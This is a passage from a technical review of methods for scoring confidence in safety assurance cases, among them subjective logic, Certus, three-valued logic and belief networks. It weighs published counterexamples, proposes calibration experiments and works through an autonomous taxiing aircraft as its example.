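They acknowledge several unsolved problems. Multiplication and cumulative fusion require independent evidence, but the metrics for a learned component often come from the same data or model. If two teams each reported the same 98 successful runs, cumulative fusion would halve the uncertainty from 0.02 to 0.01 without any new information. Averaging fusion would leave it at 0.02, but someone must first notice the overlap. The number of conditional opinions also grows with the size of the argument. Engineers still need an intuitive way to translate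 between opinions and ordinary words.

### Updating opinions during operation

An opinion can also change while the system runs, so it suits a dynamic assurance case. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, try this on a network that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In tests before deployment, the network found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a detection rate of 95.66%. With *W* = 2, these counts give an opinion of (0.9558, 0.0434, 0.0008) on the performance claim. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues then add some uncertainty by hand because they can't be sure of the test data's quality.

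During operation, a monitor examines ten frames at a time. A frame counts as a violation if the network misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. The monitor turns the ten results into an opinion, which updates the claim in two steps:

1. Fuse the new opinion with the old one, so that clean frames gradually increase belief.
2. If there were violations, move some of the belief into disbelief, in proportion to the new opinion's disbelief.

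The second step deliberately departs from Bayesian updating. With one violation in ten frames, the monitor's opinion is (0.75, 0.08, 0.17). Fusing it with the opinion from the original test counts would lower belief only from 0.9558 to 0.9555, a drop too small to notice. If the penalty then moves 8% of the belief, belief falls to about 0.88. Returning to the original level would take more than 400 clean windows, though the uncertainty that Herd, Heinemann and colleagues add by hand would shorten the recovery.

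In a driving simulator test of the method, the network missed several cones in one scene, probably because some cones hid others. Belief in the claim dropped at once and recovered slowly. Uncertainty fell both in a scenario with repeated violations, where disbelief grew, and in one without violations, where belief grew. A short night scenario left some uncertainty because it provided too few frames.

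The results show that the rule behaves as intended, but there are several obstacles to using it on a road. The monitor counts the cones the network misses by using the simulator's record of where every cone is, which a real car would not have. For the taxiing aircraft, a separate position sensor could provide the reference position, though only where it is accurate enough. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues also assume that successive windows are independent, which they plan to relax.

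Another problem is that the tests count cones, while the monitor counts frames in which the network misses fewer than half of the cones. A network that missed 40% of the cones in every frame would never cause a violation, so belief in its performance would keep rising. The opinion also doesn't depend on the required detection rate. With these counts, claims that the rate is at least 90% and at least 97% would both get a belief of 0.9558, although the first is almost certainly true and the second is almost certainly false.

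The updated opinion is therefore more useful as a warning signal than as a probability. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues suggest that operators could respond to high disbelief by adding human oversight or collecting data for retraining, and wait until a drop persists before acting on it.

### Verbal levels and written rules

Certus, a small language that Diemert developed for scoring assurance cases, lets assessors express belief in words. Its nine levels are reject, very opposed, opposed, skeptical, uncertain, low, high, very high and certain. The assessor assigns a level to each piece of evidence and writes a rule for each step, such as "the lower of these two levels". The output is one of the same levels.

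Each confidence level is represented by a fuzzy set, which allows partial membership, so neighbouring levels can overlap. The sets lie on a scale that combines two measures, possibility and necessity. A claim is possible to the extent that the evidence does not contradict it, and necessary to the extent that the evidence supports it. With no evidence, a claim is fully possible but not at all necessary, and its level is "uncertain". A claim that the evidence rules out is not possible, and its level is "reject".

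In Diemert's example, the top claim is that a car's adaptive cruise control does not make the car less safe while the system is switched off.

| Item | Input or rule | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Failure analysis of a hardware interlock | Input | Certain |
| The interlock blocks the system's signals | Same as the analysis, but at most "high" | High |
| Inspection of the source code | Input | Very high |
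| The software sends no commands | Same as the inspection, but at most "low" | Low |
| The system will not brake or drive the car | Between the two claims above, rounded down | Low |
| Doubt: it may affect the car in some other way | Input | Low |
| It can affect the car only through brakes and engine | Opposite of the doubt, but at most "uncertain" | Skeptical |
| Top claim | Lower of the two claims it depends on, unless the second is at least "high" | Skeptical |

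The caps let the rules record engineering judgement. The code inspection was very good, but inspection alone cannot establish that software is correct, so the claim it supports is capped at "low". A colleague who disagrees can point to that line and propose a different cap, which is harder to do with a link weight of 0.3. The result also shows where evidence is missing. Better code inspections would not raise the top-level score, because nobody has provided evidence that the system affects the car only through the brakes and engine.

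The word "low" can still mislead readers. In everyday English, "low" belief in a doubt suggests that the doubt is probably unfounded, but in Certus "low" ranks above "uncertain", so it means that the doubt is slightly more believable than not. Diemert also scored a similar version of this argument with a Bayesian belief network, giving the doubt a probability of 0.20. The top claim then scored 0.67, or moderate belief that it is true. The two methods also use different rules, but part of the gap between "moderate belief" and "skeptical" comes from the different value given to the doubt.

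Certus also does not fully solve the problem of the two assessors at the intersection. Its averaging rule picks a level between the two it is given, so "certain" and "reject" would average to "uncertain", the same level as no evidence. An author who wants to keep conflict visible has to write a rule for it. Diemert and Weber acknowledge that a rule covering every combination of nine levels could become very long, though the language provides shortcuts for common cases.

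### True, false or uncertain

Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, reduce the scale to three values. The assessor marks a claim at the bottom of the argument as true or false only if the knowledge behind it is strong, and otherwise as uncertain. Strong knowledge has to meet four criteria:

- **Direction:** the evidence consistently points one way, there is enough of it, and somebody has looked for counter-evidence.
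- **Interpretation:** the meaning of the evidence is uncontroversial.
- **Source:** the people who produced it are trustworthy and have no conflict of interest, or an independent party has verified it.
- **Method:** they correctly used a recognised method, or independent experts have approved a new one.

A claim with weaker support can still enter the case as an assumption if somebody can enforce it, or can detect when it stops being true and respond.

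The values then move up the argument by ordinary logic, except that a conclusion is uncertain whenever its step's sideclaim is false or uncertain. If the sideclaim is true, the conclusion takes the value of its subclaims. For the taxiing network, if the sideclaim that the test images are representative were false, the accuracy claim would be uncertain, not false. This avoids the problem with total disbelief in Herd and colleagues' worked assessment.

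Hafver and colleagues apply the method to a learned tool that looks for cracks in images. The top claim is that the tool detects cracks as well as an expert who inspects the structure up close. The available evidence compares the tool with experts who look at the same images. For the example, Hafver and colleagues treat this evidence as strong and assume that the images cover at least the areas an expert would have inspected, since this can be checked. But it is unresolved whether experts would find more cracks on the structure itself than in images of it, so the sideclaim that links the two comparisons is uncertain, and so is the top claim.

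This result is sensible because a tool that matched experts on images might still be worse than an expert on site. The output also makes clear that the next task is to compare experts' results on the structure with their results on images. A high test score for the tool cannot compensate for the missing comparison, although it could in a weighted average.

The method is of little help when some doubt is unavoidable. If a conclusion needs all its subclaims, the method rates it "uncertain" whether the argument has one small gap or twenty serious ones. Hafver and colleagues accept this because they think nobody should accept an argument with remaining uncertainties. For a network that works outdoors, that standard could leave the top claim uncertain indefinitely, or tempt authors to relabel doubts as assumptions. Hafver and colleagues have not yet tested the method on real cases.

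They do show how to turn their rule into a probability. If *P*(*A*) is the probability that the subclaims support the conclusion and *P*(*B*) is the probability of the sideclaim, the conclusion gets

*P*(*A*) × *P*(*B*) + 0.5 × (1 − *P*(*B*)).

For the crack detector, values of 0.95 for the test results and 0.5 for the unsettled sideclaim would give about 0.73. Hafver and colleagues warn against using the formula because the result looks more precise than the knowledge behind it justifies.

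## Whether one scoring framework can serve every claim

The taxiing case depends on a proof about the controller, test results for the network and a judgement that the list of hazards is complete. An assessor can give each of these a confidence score between 0 and 1, and software can combine the scores into an overall one. Researchers disagree about whether one method should produce all the individual scores and whether the overall score means anything.

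### Four positions

Herd and colleagues want one calculus to cover the whole argument. They point out that notations such as GSN leave a lot to expert judgement, including whether a claim needs all its subclaims or only one, and how to treat conflicting evidence. If each judgement is expressed as an opinion (belief, disbelief and uncertainty) and each step as an operation on opinions, software can calculate confidence all the way up to the top claim and show how a change in one input affects the result. Whoever writes the assurance case still chooses a different operation for each kind of step, so only the format of the opinions stays the same throughout.

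Bloomfield and Rushby put logic and review first, and the assessor then picks a formula for each step. They consider Dempster-Shafer theory and its relatives plausible for judging how well evidence supports a claim, but a poor fit for the logical steps higher up, because these methods mix checking the argument with scoring it. This criticism predates the paper by Herd and colleagues by five months and applies to it only in part, because conditional opinions separate doubt about a step from doubt about its premises. However, someone writing an assurance case can still assign a generous conditional opinion to a step that nobody has reviewed.

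Zheng and colleagues sort evidence by kind. Testing provides empirical evidence, verification provides guarantees about the parts that engineers can specify exactly, and monitors enforce limits during operation. Each kind also helps the others. For example, failed tests expose errors in the models used for proofs, and proved constraints show testers where to look. Zheng and colleagues want to combine all three kinds but list how to do so as an open research problem. Their division is a reason not to collapse the evidence into one score, since a total would hide which kind is missing.

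*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against careless pooling of evidence and says that capability and safety cannot substitute for each other. A high average success rate can hide rare but severe failures, and a robot that refuses every task is safe but useless. Its framework awards a single grade from T0 to T5, but each grade applies only to a specified system, task, environment and body of evidence.

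Graydon and Holloway doubt that anyone should rely on the numbers yet. They know of little evidence that any proposed method gives trustworthy results when ordinary safety engineers use it, and they worry that readers will trust a number more than an equally unproven verbal judgement. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that readers do this. Before the Challenger disaster, engineers had serious concerns about the shuttle's seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk. Verbal judgements can mislead too. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, people interpreted "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the failure.

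The last two positions are closer than they seem. Graydon and Holloway object to using scores to decide whether a system may enter service. *CLARISSA Confidence Measures*, a set of slides on the Clarissa project's approach, also rules out that use and keeps scores for narrower purposes, such as finding weak parts of an argument.

### Twelve methods and their counterexamples

Graydon and Holloway published their review as a NASA report in 2016 and as a journal article in 2017. It covers 12 methods from 15 papers. Five of the methods use Bayesian belief networks, six use Dempster-Shafer theory or a related approach, and one uses weighted averages. In most of the papers, the only support for the method is an example that gives a plausible answer.

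In their review, Graydon and Holloway reproduced each method's published examples where they could, then changed them to see whether the answer became implausible. They kept the original rules and weights wherever possible so that a method's defenders could not easily blame strange inputs. They found counterexamples for nine methods. They could not test the other three this way, because two had no reproducible example and the third had an unsuitable one.

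One counterexample concerns a Dempster-Shafer method by Ayoub and colleagues. The top claim is that the developers have dealt with all 21 hazards. For each of the first 20, a formal proof has a "sufficiency" of 0.8, which plays the role of belief. Testing and a fault analysis together give 0.815 for the last. The method averages the 21 figures with equal weights:

(20 × 0.8 + 0.815) / 21 ≈ 0.80.

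Now suppose someone typed the wrong premises into the theorem prover for hazard 20, so that its proof shows nothing relevant. Its sufficiency drops to 0.05, but the average barely changes:

(19 × 0.8 + 0.05 + 0.815) / 21 ≈ 0.77.

The method would still accept the argument, although one hazard has no valid evidence. It would also accept the argument, with a total of 0.78, if a service record showed that hazard 21 occurs far more often than the limit allows.

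Graydon and Holloway next merge hazards 1 to 19 into a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence. They report that the total collapses to 0.079 and that the method now rejects the argument. This looks like an arithmetical slip, because they seem to have divided by 21 when only three hazards remain. The correct figure is

(0.8 + 0.05 + 0.815) / 3 ≈ 0.56.

Uncertainty would be only about 0.07, so the method might well still accept the argument. Their objection still holds in a weaker form, because a drop from 0.77 to 0.56 is far too large for a change in how the hazards are grouped.

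A second counterexample involves a belief network by Zhao, Zhang, Lu and Zeng. The claim that a system is safe depends on the elimination of two known hazards, with 90% confidence, and on the completeness of the hazard list. The published results fit the formula

0.9 × (1 − 0.04 × doubt that the list is complete).

| Confidence that the hazard list is complete | Confidence that the system is safe |
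|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90.0% |
| 85% | 89.5% |
| 0.1% | 86.4% |

An assessor who was almost certain that the developers had missed hazards would still be 86% confident in the system, because one table entry gives an incomplete list of hazards very little influence. Zhao, Zhang, Lu and Zeng themselves called that table very arbitrary.

The third example is about what a method combines, not how. The manual of a European project called SERENE contains a pattern that judges how often a system fails separately from how severe its failures are. Graydon and Holloway describe two systems with four kinds of failure each:

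| Frequency of failure | Severity in the good system | Severity in the bad system |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁹ | 10 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁵ | 10³ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 10³ | 10⁵ |
| 10⁻³ | 10 | 10⁹ |
| Total risk (frequency × severity) | about 1 | about 1,000,000 |

Both systems have the same frequencies and the same severities, and differ only in which frequency goes with which severity, so the pattern gives them identical results. A taxiing aircraft that often stops needlessly and very rarely leaves the taxiway could therefore get the same score as one that often leaves the taxiway and very rarely stops needlessly.

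### Does Bloomfield and Rushby's reply succeed?

Bloomfield and Rushby answer several of these examples in their 2025 report, mainly by arguing that the review comes first. Reviewers would not accept a claim that rests on a botched proof, so everybody would repair the case before calculating anything.

This reply works for the botched proof as long as somebody notices it. But it defends the review, not the formula, and Bloomfield and Rushby concede that their formulas are not very sensitive to one weak subclaim among many. With 19 subclaims at 95% and one at 5%, their averaging formula gives 90.5%. A subclaim at 60% is a more difficult case, because reviewers might accept it as probably true. The average is then 93.3%, compared with 95% if all 20 were equally strong. Scoring can expose such weakly supported claims, as Bloomfield and Rushby say, but only to a reader who looks at the individual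 scores.

The reply also relies heavily on reviewers, who may not judge consistently. In the study by Rohlinger and colleagues, the two people who rated defeaters agreed on some questions only slightly more often than expected by chance.

On the grouping of hazards, they consider the objection contrived. They give an example with two subclaims at 95% and 50%, which average 72.5%. Splitting the first into ten subclaims, each still at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. They answer that arguments usually divide naturally, and that if someone splits a test campaign into ten parts, confidence in each part will be lower. That isn't true of every kind of evidence, because a proof can cover each of ten parts as well as it covers the whole. Their weighted formula contains a better answer. If the original subclaim carries half the weight, each of its ten parts should carry a twentieth, and the total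 stays at

10 × 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 72.5%.

The counterexample therefore rules out equal weights but not weights based on risk. Somebody still has to justify those weights, and Graydon and Holloway found that the papers they reviewed weighted hazards equally without explaining how to choose other weights.

Bloomfield and Rushby deal convincingly with the problem of an incomplete hazard list. They treat completeness as a sideclaim and multiply by the confidence in it, so 85% confidence in the list gives 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5% for the system, and 0.1% would give almost zero. In practice, reviewers would have rejected the case long before confidence in the list fell that low.

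They also claim that the remaining counterexamples do not affect their method, but they do not discuss the one about frequency and severity. In that example, "most kinds of failure are rare" and "most kinds of failure are mild" do not together imply that the most severe kind is rare. A good reviewer should notice the invalid inference, but the method's scoring formulas would not detect it.

The reply therefore shows that a score can be harmless, and sometimes informative, after a competent review. It does not answer the more basic objection that nobody has shown the scores to be accurate. Graydon and Holloway place the burden of proof on those who propose a method, and Bloomfield and Rushby offer worked examples but no experiment. Bloomfield and Rushby do not use the total score to approve a system, but they suggest using scores to decide how much evidence a less critical system can do without.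 That is also a safety decision, because a misleading score could lead developers to drop the wrong tests.

### What practitioners do, and how long scoring takes

Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 practitioners about how they gain confidence in assurance cases. The most common methods were review (often by colleagues), looking for defeaters, and comparing the case against a checklist. The participants preferred qualitative methods. Their concerns about quantitative ones, according to Bloomfield and Rushby, included scepticism that a nuanced assessment could be "reduced to a number". The barriers to using confidence methods of any kind were extra work, poor guidance, subjective results that are hard to interpret, and doubt about whether the methods can be trusted.

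The 19 interviews can help explain why people avoid a method, but the interviewees' scepticism is weak evidence that its results are wrong. Graydon and Holloway made the same point about a survey that favoured scoring, in which 21 safety experts watched a presentation of a method and 13 agreed that it would lead to more accurate assessments. None of the experts had data on the method's accuracy, so their approval was weak evidence too.

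The complaint about extra work is easier to examine. Diemert and Weber estimate that scoring an argument of about 350 nodes takes 13 hours with Certus, 14 with Hobbs and Lloyd's belief networks and 26 with the Dempster-Shafer method of Idmessaoud and colleagues. These estimates assume that each judgement about evidence takes five minutes and that most settings keep their default values; nobody timed users. The two middle rows below apply different assumptions to the same numbers of decisions.

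| Assumption | Certus | Belief network | Dempster-Shafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 13 hours | 14 hours | 26 hours |
| Five minutes covers both Dempster-Shafer judgements about an item of evidence | 13 hours | 14 hours | 15 hours |
| 30 minutes for each judgement about evidence | 68 hours | 69 hours | 136 hours |
| No help from default settings | 270 hours | 18 hours | 34 hours |

The Dempster-Shafer method looks twice as slow almost entirely because the model allots five minutes to the decision about each item and another five to the confidence in that decision. An assessor who has just read a test report would probably make both judgements together. The figure for Certus depends instead on how often authors can use its shortcuts rather than write out a rule for every combination of levels. Diemert and Weber developed Certus, so an independent timing study would be especially useful.

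Whether the scores can be trusted matters more than how long they take to produce. Even 136 hours is not much for a system that needs years of testing, and most aircraft developers could spend that long on scoring if it reliably found weak claims.

### A proof and a test with the same score

Suppose an assessor is 99% confident in a proof that the controller tolerates nine bad estimates in a row, and 99% confident, based on test runs, that the network meets its limit. These are the same degree of belief, so a person who would accept a bet on one claim at those odds should accept it on the other. Bloomfield and Rushby, like Herd and colleagues, are therefore right that a common scale is possible in principle.

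The remaining 1% has a different source in each case, though. For the network, it comes partly from the limited number of runs, and more runs will reduce it. For the controller, it comes from the chance that the proof's model of the aircraft is wrong or that the verification tool has a bug. Running the tool again will not reduce it, but measuring how the real aircraft steers might. If these two judgements are reduced to a single number, the developers can't tell which work to do.

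It is also unclear whether assessors use the scale in the same way for proofs and for tests of neural networks. They might trust anything called a proof too much, or discount tests of neural networks too heavily. A calibration experiment could settle this. Researchers would collect several hundred claims about software and learned components whose truth they can establish independently, for example by planting faults or by testing far more thoroughly than the original developers did. Assessors would see only the original evidence and score each claim. If their scores are well calibrated, about 90% of the claims scored at around 90% will be true, whether the evidence was a proof, a test or a service record.

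With 200 such claims for each kind of evidence, the standard error would be about two percentage points, which is small enough to detect a ten-point difference. Scores close to 1 are much harder to check. By the 3/*n* formula, confirming a score of 99.9% would take about 3,000 claims with that score, none of them false. Safety-critical systems often need confidence this high, so the experiment could validate lower scores but leave the most important ones untested.

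### Shared causes of error

Belief networks, subjective logic and the step-by-step formulas can all account for a shared cause once someone has found it, but finding it is the practical problem. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that redundant components may share software, communication, calibration or power, and an argument diagram might not show any of these dependencies.

A flaw shared by several tests can limit how much confidence they provide together. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the taxiing images have wrong position labels, and that if they do, the network is inaccurate but passes every test that uses those labels. Confidence in the network's accuracy then cannot exceed 95%, however many of these tests it passes. An assessor who treated three of the tests as independent, each providing 90% confidence, would calculate 99.9%.

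To test whether scoring helps, researchers could give teams several versions of the taxiing case and plant a shared fault, such as the labelling error, in half of them. Some teams would draw a belief network, others would use subjective logic or the step-by-step formulas, and a control group would review the case without scoring it. The researchers would compare how often each group found the fault and how often it raised a false alarm. Drawing a belief network might well help, since it forces people to ask what depends on what. But if the control group did equally well after a prompt to list shared causes, the benefit would come from looking for dependencies rather than from assigning probabilities.

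### Whether scores predict anything

The closest thing to a test in the papers that Graydon and Holloway reviewed is an experiment by Cyra and Górski with 31 master's students. When a student rated the same conclusion twice, the two ratings typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 of a level, depending on the kind of argument. The results of Cyra and Górski's method differed from the students' ratings by about the same amount, 0.7 to 1.1 levels. This suggests that a formula can approximate people's judgments of an argument, but it does not show that those judgments were right. Some of the agreement also arose because the same experiment supplied the method's parameters.

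Graydon and Holloway propose three kinds of study. The first would test whether different assessors get similar scores when they apply a method to the same argument. The second would test whether different but acceptable arguments for the same system get similar scores. The third would test whether higher scores go with fewer accidents across many systems. Repeatability alone would prove little, because a method that always reports "medium" confidence is perfectly repeatable.

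Accidents are rare and most safety cases are confidential, so the third study could take decades. Researchers could do a faster version in a simulator. They could train 40 versions of the taxiing network, from poor to excellent, and have separate teams write and score a case for each from a small set of tests. They would then run each version 100,000 times. At one minute per run, this would take a thousand simulators about 67 hours. The scoring would add nothing unless it ranked the versions better than the simple pass rate in the teams' own tests. The experiment would not show how well scores predict failures on a real taxiway, which the simulator may misrepresent.

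Companies could also save the score of every claim when an assessor accepts a case, then check a few years later which claims had to be withdrawn or corrected. If low-scoring claims failed no more often than high-scoring ones, the scores would not even help find weak spots.

### The argument against a single score

The total would be a poor summary even if the score for each claim were accurate. Suppose the taxiing case needs the network, the controller and the brakes to work, and that the three are independent. In one design, the assessor has 97% confidence in each, which gives 0.97³ ≈ 0.91. In another, confidence is 99.9% in the network and the controller but 91.4% in the brakes, which also gives 0.91. The first design needs a little more evidence for every component, whereas the second needs someone to examine the brakes. An assessor who saw only the total could not give either team useful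 advice.

In a total, strong claims can also offset a weak one, as in the hazard example, even when the rest of the case depends on the weak claim. Anyone who knows that the total matters can also raise it by collecting more of whatever evidence is easiest to get.

The regulator can decide whether to approve a system without a total score, by setting a threshold for each essential claim and rejecting the system if any claim falls below its threshold. This answers the best argument for a total, which is that the regulator has to make a single decision. Such thresholds can be crude, and a claim just below its threshold might deserve acceptance if a backup is unusually strong. The developers should then make the backup part of the argument, where reviewers can examine it, instead of using an average that hides how one score offsets another.

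### Scoring the taxiing aircraft

For the taxiing aircraft, a sensible choice today is to score each claim with a method that suits its evidence and calculate a total only after the review.

| Claim | How to score it | What to report with the score |
|---|---|---|
| At most one run in a million leaves the taxiway | Conservative Bayesian inference | The prior belief and its evidence; the number of failure-free runs |
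| At most one run in 100 contains a dangerous sequence of estimates | The same method, using complete runs | Results for each kind of light and weather; the network build |
| The controller tolerates nine bad estimates in a row | Record whether the proof succeeded, then score its assumptions | The assumptions and how somebody checked each one |
| The test runs represent the operating domain | An opinion with belief, disbelief and uncertainty | The conditions with few or no runs |
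| The backup and brakes fail independently of the network | A belief network that includes fog, dirt and shared power | The result with and without independence |
| The hazard list is complete | No number | Who searched, how they searched and which defeaters remain open |

The hazard list gets no score because nobody has a good basis for one, and a guess of 95% would look like a measurement. The reviewers should decide whether the search for hazards was thorough enough to proceed. The crew needs an alarm threshold for the runtime measure of the aircraft's position, along with the rates of missed and false alarms. That measure should stay out of the total score because it describes one moment of one run.

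If a regulator still wants a total, the assessor should give a range. Suppose the reviewers have accepted the argument and the claim about excursions rests on four others, with invented scores of 0.95 for the network, 0.98 for the proof's assumptions, 0.95 for the failure rates of the backup and brakes, and 0.80 for their independence from the network. Multiplying gives 0.71, but only if doubts about the four claims are themselves unrelated. Without that assumption, confidence that all four are true lies between

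0.95 + 0.98 + 0.95 + 0.80 − 3 = 0.68

and 0.80, the lowest of the four scores. The report should give this range, name the weakest claim, list the open defeaters and accepted residual doubts, and state the network build and operating conditions to which everything applies. In this example, perfect evidence for the other three claims could not raise confidence above 0.80. The developers should therefore spend their next test budget on finding out whether the backup and brakes still work when fog blinds the camera.
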